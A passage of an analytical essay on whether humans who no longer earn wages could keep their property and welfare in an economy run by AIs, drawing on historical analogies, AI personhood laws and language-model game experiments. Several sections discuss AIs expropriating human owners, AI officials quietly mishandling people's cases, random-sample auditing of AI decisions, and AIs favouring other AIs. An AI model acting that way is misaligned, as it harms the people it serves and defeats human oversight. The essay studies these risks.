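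Free Black people, who were closest to the line, were less secure. They could own property in much of the South, but in 1859 Arkansas ordered them to leave the state by the start of 1860 or be sold into servitude. Assadi thinks type A would fear this kind of expansion. Free Black Southerners had good reason to fear it but too little power to prevent it. Assadi's argument works only if the AIs in danger of being next are strong enough to stop the others.

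Slavery differs from Assadi's scenario in an important way, because slaveholders wanted people's work and he is writing about people whose work is worthless. He could also reply that most Africans entered American society as captives, whereas humans would enter the AI economy already owning much of it. German Jews are a closer comparison on this point because they had owned shops, houses and shares under the same laws as their neighbours. The Nazi regime then forced them to sell cheaply and later confiscated what was left. Other Germans bought the businesses, and the market for other property in the country didn't collapse.

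Assadi regards the Holocaust as the product of an irrational ideology, and so as a poor guide to what a calculating AI would do. But his argument depends on how the other owners react, whatever the robbers' motives. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote that he had not spoken out when "they" came for others. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent. He did learn that the persecution could spread to more groups, but only after it had spread, and too few Germans learned this in time to matter.

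The end of slavery also counts against the claim that taking one group's property frightens everyone else. Abolition justly wiped out the slaveholders' most valuable legal property, and outside the District of Columbia they got almost nothing for it. The Fourteenth Amendment then banned any compensation. Yet the length of the country's railways roughly doubled between 1865 and 1873, so investors evidently didn't conclude that their railway shares would be taken next. If people can distinguish between kinds of property in this way, AIs could probably distinguish human owners from AI owners.

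### Hume's powerless creatures

The philosopher David Hume described the same problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never make people feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought people should treat them gently out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. He thought the creatures could own nothing in their own right: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

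Hume believed that rules of property exist because they are useful to those who follow them. If the stronger side could break the rules without inconvenience, the rules would have no use and nobody would adopt them. Assadi has much the same theory, so to answer Hume he has to show that robbing powerless owners would inconvenience the strong, not just that property is useful. He argues that it would, because the strong would then fear one another.

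That fear does not arise in Hume's example, because he treats people as a single group facing the creatures. A few lines later, he considers a stronger group that is divided. He writes that men in many countries had made women incapable of owning property and, acting together, were strong enough to keep it that way. But he thought women could usually use their charm to break up the men's alliance and gain a share in society's rights. He was far too optimistic. In England, a wife's earnings and belongings generally went to her husband until Parliament changed the law in 1870 and 1882, more than a century after Hume wrote.

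Parliament was then entirely male, so some men did eventually side with women. Those men had wives and daughters, and they didn't have to expect to become women to support the reform. Idle humans could need similar allies among the AIs, but Assadi's argument gives powerful AIs a reason to side with humans only if they expect to end up in the humans' position.

Humans can still make AIs feel their resentment, so Hume's passage doesn't yet describe humans. It would apply once they had lost both that power and the economic value of their work.

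### Whether AIs can own property in 2026

An AI has property to protect only if the law lets it own some. As of 2026, no country or American state appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Software can control a cryptocurrency wallet or manage a company's accounts, but the money legally belongs to a person or an organisation.

Four American states have barred AI from legal personhood, the status that lets a human or a corporation own property, sign contracts and go to court. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these laws, lists the four as Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, and counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's took effect as a public act on April 28, 2026, according to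 FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

The laws differ in scope. As *Legal Personhood of Potential People* explains, Idaho also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah adds land, weather and plants. Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type from the word "person" in the state code. In Elect Michele's *Machines are tools people are persons*, the law's sponsor says that this word determines who can sue or enter into contracts, and that the law leaves corporate law unchanged.

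Other states have considered similar bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists it as still in committee at its last recorded action, on April 21. According to the official analysis of the Ohio Legislature's *H.B. 469*, that bill would bar an AI from owning, controlling or holding title to any form of property, and would assign any such assets to the person responsible for the AI. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood* describes a Missouri bill that would also prevent AIs from owning property.

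Supporters of these laws want humans to remain responsible for the harm AIs do. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* acknowledges that they also have a safety argument, since personhood could let AIs legally accumulate resources and power. Assadi expects AIs to end up controlling most property in any case, because they will be more productive than people and will invest what they earn.

Assadi's proposal also gives companies less reason to build AIs, since an AI that owns its wages might keep them. He replies that companies would have to train AIs to want to repay the cost of building them, which would reward companies for solving alignment, the problem of making AIs share their developers' aims. Alternatively, the law could give the developer a share of each AI's earnings. Filan objects that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could make it safe directly. Assadi agrees that property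 rights would then add little at first, but he expects later AIs' values to drift and wants the rights in place before they do.

Legislatures can repeal the exclusion laws, and the laws make little practical difference while AIs have no right to property anywhere else. They would matter much more during the long period of shared work that Assadi is counting on. Under a law like Ohio's bill, an AI could work beside humans for decades and still own nothing by the time human work became worthless, so it would have no savings that robbing humans could put at risk.

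## Would states keep enforcing the claims of people they no longer need?

A share, a deed or a pension has value only to the extent that courts, police and legislatures uphold the holder's claim. John Perry held a $10,000 American government bond that promised repayment in gold coin of a fixed standard. Congress cancelled all such promises in 1933, and the government then cut the gold value of the dollar by about 41%, so Perry asked for $16,931 in the new dollars. In Perry v. United States (1935), the Supreme Court agreed that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise. But it ruled that Perry had suffered no loss he could recover, so he was still owed only $10,000.

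Even if AIs left human property alone because they feared losing their own, people living off their property would need the government to keep enforcing their claims once it no longer needed their work.

### Losing property without a robbery

Governments and companies can reduce the value of a claim without breaking any law. Suppose a retired woman owns a bond that pays $4,000 a year. If prices rise by 10% a year, after ten years that payment will buy only what $1,540 buys today. She also owns 10,000 of a company's one million shares, which earn her $100,000 of the $10 million it pays in dividends each year. If the company issues nine million new shares to its AI managers as pay, her part of the same payout falls to $10,000, even though she still owns 10,000 shares. Shareholders can often challenge such a deal in court, but that helps her only if a judge is willing to stop it.

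A land tax can force people out of their homes. Suppose a man owns his house and lives on $40,000 a year from shares. Companies want his plot for a data centre and would pay $60,000 a year to rent it. The government taxes all land at 80% of what it could earn, so his bill is $48,000, more than his income. He has to move out, but he can let the plot and keep $12,000 a year after tax. If the government raises the tax to 110% of the rent, his bill is $66,000. He then loses $6,000 a year even if he lets the plot, and nobody will buy it from him. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use this point in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) to explain why land taxes can raise only a limited amount of money.

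New rules can have the same effect. If owners had to answer every legal notice within a minute or lose their property, the rule would apply to everyone, but only AIs and people who employed them could comply.

None of these measures singles out humans, which makes them harder to resist than a robbery. An AI that kept its wealth in chips and software would lose little from a heavy land tax, and might gain from how the government spent the money. But inflation also hurts AIs that hold bonds, and dilution hurts AIs that hold shares. People would therefore probably be safest owning the same kinds of assets as powerful AIs, because those AIs would have their own reasons to oppose anything that lowered the assets' value.

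### Why governments provide for their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens largely because they can't function without them. Citizens influence a government openly by voting, but also because it needs their work, taxes and military service. A government that wanted a productive economy had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Dictatorships depend on people too, if only to staff their secret police.

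If AIs did most of the work, governments would get much of their revenue from taxing AI companies, and could use AIs as soldiers, police and clerks. Even if elections continued, governments would gain less by keeping citizens educated and content, and lose less by taking away their rights. This could happen without any AI turning against humans. Governments could hand one function after another to AIs because AIs did it more cheaply, or because a rival state had already done so.

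Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, and they can affect who stays in power. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason. They think a government that no longer taxed workers would have little to gain by funding schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers. They also expect competition between countries to discourage a basic income, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for one could fall behind.

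These arguments are better at explaining how citizens gained their rights than at showing that citizens would lose them. A government may have introduced voting because it needed soldiers, but people who can already vote can demand schools even if the schools don't pay for themselves. Governments also spend heavily on people who will never work again. Drago and Laine accept that a strong democracy could escape the curse. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether democracy can survive when the government's money no longer comes from its citizens' work.

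### What oil money does to governments

Some governments already have little economic need for most of their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource, usually oil, that few citizens help to produce.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether such states are less democratic, using 2,183 yearly observations of 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its democracy rating (0 to 10) five years later. The comparison allowed for the state's income, earlier rating, Muslim population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Dependence on oil at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lowered the rating by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals also lowered it, but exports of food and other farm goods, which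 employ more people and earn governments less, did not.

The evidence about why oil hinders democracy is weaker. If the reason is that oil frees governments from taxing people, accounting for taxes should remove much of the effect. When Ross did this, the effect shrank by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. He also cites John Waterbury, who found little sign that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy. Ross did find that oil wealth went with higher military spending, so some oil states may have relied more on force.

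Ross's result also depends on comparing countries that may differ in many ways besides oil. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) made that second kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. If oil hinders democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, once it starts earning money from oil. They found no systematic tendency for this to happen. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that in 45 of them, resources had either helped democracy or made no difference to it.

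Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the 1970s. No country produced significant amounts of oil before 1918. Foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country only with itself.

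Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had no comparison group. Those countries had become slightly more democratic on average, but countries without oil had democratized much more. Lall supported Andersen and Ross in a 2017 reanalysis that filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, found that 33 of 36 countries were more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. Many other countries became more democratic in the same decades, but 15 years after the peak, the democracy scores of countries with declining production had gained an average of nine percentage points relative to the rest. Citizens of an AI economy couldn't count on a similar shift toward democracy because, as Drago and Laine note, AI doesn't run out.

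There is fairly good evidence that oil has helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s, but this is much weaker evidence that a working democracy would abandon its citizens. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its national oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

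Losing political power also doesn't always mean losing income. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two dictatorships that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The contrast is a little unfair because Equatorial Guinea produced no oil until the early 1990s, but the two rulers did use the money differently. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend more on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people for long, since a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less reason to fear one.

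Qatar is a closer parallel to a society that lives on the work of AIs. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its population and do almost all the private-sector work, while citizens get free health care and often well-paid government jobs. Qatar could replace most of its citizens' work quite easily, but they have kept their privileges. They also command the army and the police, and the foreigners can't vote.

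### Samurai, princes and pensioners

Japan's samurai had received hereditary stipends, mostly in rice, in return for military service. The new national government took over these payments when it abolished the feudal domains in 1871, and the stipends took up roughly a third of its revenue. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a warrior class. It then taxed the stipends, offered to buy them out, converted them from rice to cash, and in 1876 forced all remaining recipients to exchange them for government bonds.

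The richest samurai got the worst terms. Those with the largest stipends got bonds worth five years' payments at 5% interest, which yielded a quarter of their old income. Those with the smallest stipends got bonds worth up to 14 years' payments at 7%, which yielded 98%, though many of these stipends had already been too small to live on. The government honoured the bonds, but it also printed money, and the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, so the interest, which was fixed in yen, bought about half as much rice.

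The samurai probably got some compensation for their lost stipends because they were numerous and armed. Tens of thousands of them rebelled in 1877, and a mostly conscript army defeated them. Most of the leaders who abolished the stipends were samurai themselves, but they had government salaries and no longer depended on stipends. An AI economy might likewise have human ministers who did little to protect other humans. Many former samurai got by because they could still work as officials, policemen and teachers, which wouldn't be possible for people whose work had lost its value.

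India's princes had a stronger legal guarantee. Between 1947 and 1949, more than 500 princely states joined India, and their rulers gave up power. In return, the government promised the rulers tax-free annual payments called privy purses, which the 1950 constitution guaranteed. The payments ranged from less than 200 rupees to 5 million rupees a year. India paid them for about two decades. By 1970 they cost less than 50 million rupees a year, a tiny part of the national budget.

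Prime Minister Indira Gandhi tried to abolish the privy purses in 1970, but her constitutional amendment failed in the upper house by a fraction of a vote. The president then withdrew official recognition from all the princes, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had acted illegally. Gandhi called an election and won by a landslide. In December 1971, about a year after the ruling, she passed an amendment that ended both the recognition and the payments, without compensation. By then the princes had no armies, fewer than 300 of them received a purse, and very few voters could expect ever to benefit from one. The princes did keep much of their other property, and some won seats in parliament.

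Retired Americans have a weaker legal claim than the princes had. In Flemming v. Nestor (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that workers don't acquire a property right in Social Security, the national pension, by paying into it. Congress can change the benefits at any time. But Social Security has paid monthly pensions since 1940, and since 1975 they have risen automatically with prices. When the system ran short of money in 1983, Congress raised the full pension age from 65 to as much as 67, but only for people born in 1938 or later. The changes for existing pensioners were much smaller, such as a six-month delay in the annual increase and a tax on some of the benefits of those with higher incomes.

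Pensioners are numerous and vote at high rates. About 76% of Americans aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Workers also have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves, which gives them reasons to support pensioners that AIs may not have. Assadi said on AXRP that he didn't want to rely much on the analogy with pensioners because people have special norms about the old.

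Votes and relatives weren't enough to protect Greek pensioners after 2010. The government had run out of money, and it repeatedly cut existing pensions because its foreign lenders, who would never draw a Greek pension themselves, insisted on cuts. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could come under similar pressure to cut payments to people, even if every human voter wanted to keep them.

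### When AIs do the enforcing

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human soldiers and police limit a government. If the government does too much harm to the people they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. For example, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup in August 1991, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

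An AI police force might be better than a human one at enforcing ordinary claims. It wouldn't take bribes from a landlord, and it could investigate the theft of a poor woman's savings as thoroughly as a bank robbery. But governments would find AIs attractive partly because they would obey. People's property would depend entirely on what the legislature made lawful if AIs carried out every lawful order, or on the president if they carried out every presidential order. AIs trained to refuse illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, but only as long as nobody retrained them.

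AIs that ran the administration for their own ends could do great harm without openly disobeying anyone. They could lose a pensioner's file, overvalue her land or schedule her appeal ten years away. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AIs could make laws too complicated for people to understand without help. People could use their own AI lawyers, but they would then have to trust those AIs.

Humans could discover widespread abuse by checking a small random sample of decisions. If an AI official wrongly seized 1,000 homes and auditors examined one decision in a thousand at random, they would have about a 63% chance of examining at least one of the seizures. They would still have to recognise that it was wrong, perhaps with the help of another AI, and someone would need the power to reverse it. Anthropic's monitoring already works somewhat like this, but Anthropic can switch its agents off,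 which a government that relied on AIs for its police and army might not be able to do.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think people could keep democratic control even if the economy didn't need them, because power can also come from the ability to destroy things, and AI may spread that ability widely. They suggest that people could deliberately preserve a kind of power that used to come from their jobs, just as people whose work no longer keeps them fit can go to the gym. This is possible, but a government that feared its citizens would have a strong reason to use AI to disarm them.

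### Living on capital income

If governments kept enforcing property rights, people might live very well without working. Trammell and Patel, like Restrepo, expect nearly all income to go to the owners of capital once machines can do every job. They also think investment returns will probably be many times higher than 5% a year. At a hypothetical return of 30% after inflation, $10,000 would grow to about $138,000 in ten years and could then provide about $41,000 a year indefinitely.

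But many people have nothing to invest. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. About half of what the poorer half owns is property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City would do little to help an automated economy grow, so its value might not rise much. Small investors may also miss the best returns, because most people can't invest in privately held firms. Those firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

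Even people who own shares could fall behind if AIs outbid them for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. If a woman's dividends grew tenfold but her food and rent costs grew twentyfold, she would be worse off.

Human owners could also lose influence without losing any money. Trammell and Patel expect the world to end up belonging to those who start out rich, save nearly everything and invest well. They mostly have human families in mind, but an AI that could own property might save more than any family. Suppose an AI and a human start with equal wealth that returns 30% a year. The AI reinvests everything, while the human spends half the return. After 20 years, the human is 16 times richer than at the start, but owns only 8% of their combined wealth.

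According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to expect AI to dominate everything while property law stays stable. Both could hold if AIs reliably obey owners and courts, but that is a large assumption. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that key assumptions in economic debates about AI are often unstated, and sometimes false or absurd.

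In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Albrecht examines Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He finds that their argument mixes several separate issues, including how fast equipment wears out. This matters because owners can't spend everything their machines earn. If a robot earns $100,000 a year but its owner must set aside $80,000 a year to replace it, she has only $20,000 to live on.

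### Protecting the claims by law

*The Intelligence Curse* recommends developing technology that keeps people economically relevant, so that governments and companies still have a reason to invest in them. Trammell and Patel think any plan to keep the economy permanently dependent on human labour is hopeless. If they are right, such technology could still give people time to secure legal protections while they have bargaining power.

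Trammell and Patel would tax large fortunes at higher rates. They would also tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a grant for every baby. They want to redistribute capital itself, not only the income from it, so that many people keep some power over how it is used. They also suggest helping small investors pool their savings to get better returns. Governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, because someone with no wages who spent it all could never earn it back.

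Owners could avoid the tax by investing in other countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax on capital. If she puts all her new investment in the other, she will have twice as much there as in the first after about eight years at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need international agreement, which they expect to be very hard to get.

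Any legal protection for human claims also faces a conflict between people who own capital and people who don't. A constitutional ban on heavy capital taxes would protect human shareholders from a government controlled by AIs, but it would also stop a democratic government from using those taxes to help people who own nothing. A public fund that paid everyone the same dividend would reduce this conflict. Unlike the princes' purses, it would have millions of beneficiaries. If it paid dividends from shares instead of a fixed sum, inflation would also be less likely to destroy their value.

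In 2016, Alaska cut its annual oil dividend by about half, even though residents could vote, nearly all of them were entitled to the payment, and the state still needed their work. The governor vetoed part of the money for the dividend after oil prices had collapsed, and each recipient got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state constitution protects the oil fund's principal but not the annual payment, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year.

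## Would AIs cooperate with humans who cannot repay them?

If humans had no work to sell, no way to deter the seizure of their property and no government willing to enforce their claims, they would depend on AIs that helped them without expecting anything in return. People sometimes help others this way. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a country she doesn't plan to visit again. The waiter can't return the favour, and nobody she knows will hear about it.

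An AI that helps humans because it calculates that it will benefit will stop when it no longer expects to. But training or experience can also give an AI a disposition to help, which Hendrycks calls a "learned intuitive habit", and the AI may then help without doing the calculation. His argument that reciprocity lasts only while humans are useful is much weaker for such an AI.

### Habits that outlast their reasons

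In *The Evolution of Morality*, the philosopher Richard Joyce distinguishes between behaviour and the psychological mechanisms that produce it. A mechanism that evolved because it was useful can also produce behaviour that has no use. For example, people evolved a strong appetite for sugar when food was scarce, and they still have it now that it makes many of them ill.

An AI that learned to help people while they were useful might keep helping them when they no longer are. Or an AI that learned to care about other AIs might extend that concern to humans, as people extend theirs to whales and stray dogs. Factory farming seems to count against this hope, but some people campaign to abolish it even though they gain nothing, which a purely selfish account of altruism doesn't explain.

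People's concern for animals is a good reason to think that unrewarded help is possible, but it is less reassuring about who would get that help. Many people who would never hurt a dog eat pigs, and farmers who were fond of their old horses saved only some of them. Those who are cared for also don't always get what they would choose. People who love their dogs still decide where the dogs live and whether they breed.

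How long an AI's habit of helping lasts depends partly on how the AI learns. Companies usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so the model doesn't become less helpful when its users stop paying. The habit lasts at least until the company trains a replacement. An AI that kept learning from its own results could lose the habit sooner if helping were no longer rewarded.

An AI might also help humans because it concluded that helping was right. Hendrycks points out that this depends on moral claims being true or false, the true ones being good for humans, and AIs acting on them. An AI that wanted to maximise pleasure might replace people with AIs that felt more of it. An AI that followed Kant's ethics might refuse to kill people or lie to them, but do little to help them live well. These are good reasons not to rely on moral reasoning to make AIs cooperate, but they don't show that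 it would fail.

### How quickly competition could erode generosity

The main objection to relying on such habits is that competition could remove them. Hendrycks cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who argued that a population of altruists is unstable even if all of them benefit from altruism. A few selfish individuals can exploit the others' generosity, do better, and spread. Hendrycks expects the same of AIs because even if some developers build altruistic ones, others will build less altruistic, more competitive ones.

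How fast selfish AIs would displace generous ones depends on the share of resources that helping uses. Suppose 99% of AIs help humans who can't repay them, 1% don't, and all of them use their remaining resources to make copies of themselves. If helping uses a fifth of an AI's resources, the selfish AIs will be half the population after about 21 cycles of training and deployment. Lo and Zhao estimate that each cycle takes three months to a year, so this would take between 5 and 21 years. If helping uses only 1%, it would take about 457 cycles, or more than a century.

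Generosity could also take a smaller share of the economy over time. If keeping everyone comfortable took 10% of the economy, and the economy then grew a thousandfold, the same help would take 0.01%. At that level, selection would need more than 10,000 years to make selfish AIs half the population. The share wouldn't shrink this way if the land people lived on rose in value as fast as the economy grew. Yudkowsky is right that an indifferent AI would have no reason to give up even a small share, but an AI that already cares about people could sustain its concern much more easily if helping them took so little.

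Developers could remove generosity much faster than selection would. A company that found its agents giving away 1% of their computing time might treat this as a fault and train it out of the next version. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment can fade once the incentives for it end. So when helping humans takes few resources, the habit could last a long time, but only if nobody who controls training wants to remove it.

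### Generosity as a by-product of reciprocity

*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) offers an explanation, based on a computer simulation, of why people are generous to strangers they don't expect to meet again.

In each generation, the simulation sorted 500 agents into pairs. In the paper's most detailed examples, half of the pairs met only once and half met repeatedly. Helping lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. Each agent had an unreliable clue about whether its pair would meet again, then chose either to play tit-for-tat or to never help. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring.

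Agents in the first generation almost never helped a partner they believed they would meet only once. After 10,000 generations, agents with that belief helped 87% of the time if repeated relationships lasted five rounds on average, and 96% of the time if they lasted ten.

The agents helped because wrongly refusing lost them much more than wrongly helping. An agent that believed it was in a one-time meeting was wrong 16% of the time. If its partner was willing to cooperate, helping in a real one-time meeting lost 1. Refusing in a five-round relationship gained 3 at once but gave up five rounds worth 2 each, a net loss of 7. A 16% chance of losing 7 is worse than an 84% chance of losing 1, so helping was the better choice even though it was usually a mistake. When a better clue reduced the error rate to 7%, agents still helped in 47% of the meetings they believed were one-time if relationships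 lasted ten rounds.

Delton and colleagues got a similar result when they let the agents' beliefs evolve instead of their willingness to help. The agents came to need a lot of evidence before concluding that a meeting was a one-off, so they helped in about 60% of the meetings that really were one-offs.

Other researchers disagree about whether this explains human generosity. Delton and colleagues replied to a letter from McNally and Tanner about flexible strategies and forgiveness. Zefferman rejects the explanation in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*. One limitation is that the agents had only two options. An agent that refused a stranger once but helped if they met again could avoid wasting help on one-time partners and still keep most of the benefit of a long relationship, as long as its partners forgave the first refusal.

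The simulation is also weak evidence that AIs would help people who can't repay them. The agents became generous because repeated exchange was so profitable. When help is worth 3 and repeated interactions last ten rounds, an agent should help a willing partner if the chance of meeting repeatedly is at least about 6%. If help is worth only 1.2, the chance has to be at least 56%, and at 1.1 the agent does better to refuse even if it is certain of ten rounds. An AI might also know quite well which humans could repay it, so it would have less reason to err on the side of helping.

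The important question for humans is whether generosity would persist after exchange stopped being beneficial. Delton and colleagues didn't test this, because the benefits of exchange stayed the same throughout each simulation.

### Language models in repeated games

Experiments with language models provide more direct evidence about AI. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play a series of two-player games with each other, with simple programmed strategies and with people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. In the prisoner's dilemma, which resembles the two farmers' choice, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner had refused once, according to the 2023 preprint. A player that behaved this way would stop cooperating with a human the first time that person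 failed to repay it.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between companies' models and between generations, so the behaviour of a model as old as GPT-4 is a poor guide to that of newer ones.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a more recent model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has also since superseded. The 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In every round, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 37. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

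Participants who played GPT-5.2 without talking to it cooperated in 49% of rounds. A chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to only 85%. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round and cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

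GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games. When cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always been the first to refuse. When the players couldn't chat, one of people's two main strategies was never to cooperate, so Hendrycks has some reason to worry that others will exploit generous AIs.

But GPT-5.2's cooperation may not have been generous. A player who refused gained 7 points immediately but risked losing 13 in each later round, or 52 over the average of four rounds still to come. A purely selfish player would therefore cooperate as long as it expected its partner to do the same. GPT-5.2 also behaved much like a tit-for-tat player and punished refusals for longer than people did, which makes it seem less likely that it would keep helping a partner who gave nothing back.

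In some experiments, AI agents seem to act more from habit than calculation. A calculating player should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier research in which the likelihood of another round didn't affect GPT-4's behavior. In another experiment they cite, two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates almost regardless of that likelihood or the reward for cooperating.

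### Gifts to people with no power

In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the game as a pure measure of concern for others, because the recipient can't return a favour or retaliate.

Several researchers have given this choice to language models. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the model has between $5 and $15 to divide. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) specifies that the recipient is human. The model has 100 or 300 tokens to divide, and its prompt describes the other player as a participant from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, whose tokens will be converted into a cash bonus.

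A model's generosity in these games partly reflects its instructions. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) examines how system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, affect its behavior. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the model either "generous" or "egoistic" in its system prompt, then asks it to divide $100. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models designed to reason before answering gave more when the researchers induced sadness. If a few words or a simulated mood can change how much a model gives, its generosity could depend heavily on who writes its instructions.

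A dictator game with a powerless recipient also can't show how much the possibility of repayment affects a model's giving without a comparison to an otherwise identical recipient who could repay. A model that gives $40 to the powerless recipient might give the other the same amount or twice as much.

### Would AIs rather deal with other AIs?

Even a helpful AI might prefer to help other AIs. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour things that another model has described. They gave five models, all now outdated (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5), a human's description and a model's description of each item and asked them to choose. Human judges made some of the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI's description.

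| Items | Models, GPT-4's text | People, GPT-4's text | Models, GPT-3.5's text | People, GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| 100 scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| 250 films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The difference is large for products, but there were only 13 human judges, so the human percentages are uncertain. Poor human writing probably isn't the whole explanation. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) points out that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and academics put a lot of effort into their abstracts.

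The preference doesn't seem to be specific to a model's own text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices and found that models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points more than their general tastes would predict. The uncertainty range was −0.8 to 4.6 points, so there may be no such effect. The order of the descriptions mattered much more, deciding at least 40% of the choices in half of the runs where Żatuchin could check.

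The models also did not know who had written the descriptions. They responded to style, so a person who paid an AI to write her advertisement would get the same advantage. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax" on people who deal with AIs. Their results suggest that humans could lose customers to AIs while they still had something worth selling, because an AI that can choose its partners might pass over a human with an equally good offer. The results provide little evidence about how an AI would treat someone with nothing to sell.

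In other experiments, models knew whom they were dealing with. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measures how often models go along with a majority. Without group labels, they did so 13.3% of the time. When the majority consisted of AIs and the contrasting group was human, the rate rose to 17.4%. The increase is statistically significant but small. In a 1990 study of people, belonging to the same group as the majority raised conformity from 32% to 58%. An AI could also trust other AIs' answers slightly more without caring more about their interests.

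*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) is more relevant. Its 64 agents divide payoffs between a member of their own group and a member of another, and any gain for one is a loss for the other. In one version, both groups consist of agents. In a second, the agents learn that the other group is entirely human. Comparing the two can show whether agents favour other agents over humans, but not whether they would treat useful humans better than useless ones.

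*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2025) lets models change partners in a game where they contribute to a common pot, but all the players are models (Mistral, Llama3, Gemma3 and Phi3), so the game doesn't test how they treat humans.

None of these experiments varied whether an otherwise identical partner could repay. Anwar and Georgalos varied the chat and who the partner was, Laurito and colleagues varied the writing, and the recipient could not repay in any version of the dictator games. The results therefore can't distinguish an AI that cares about humans from one that expects something in return.

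### Why points are a poor substitute for resources

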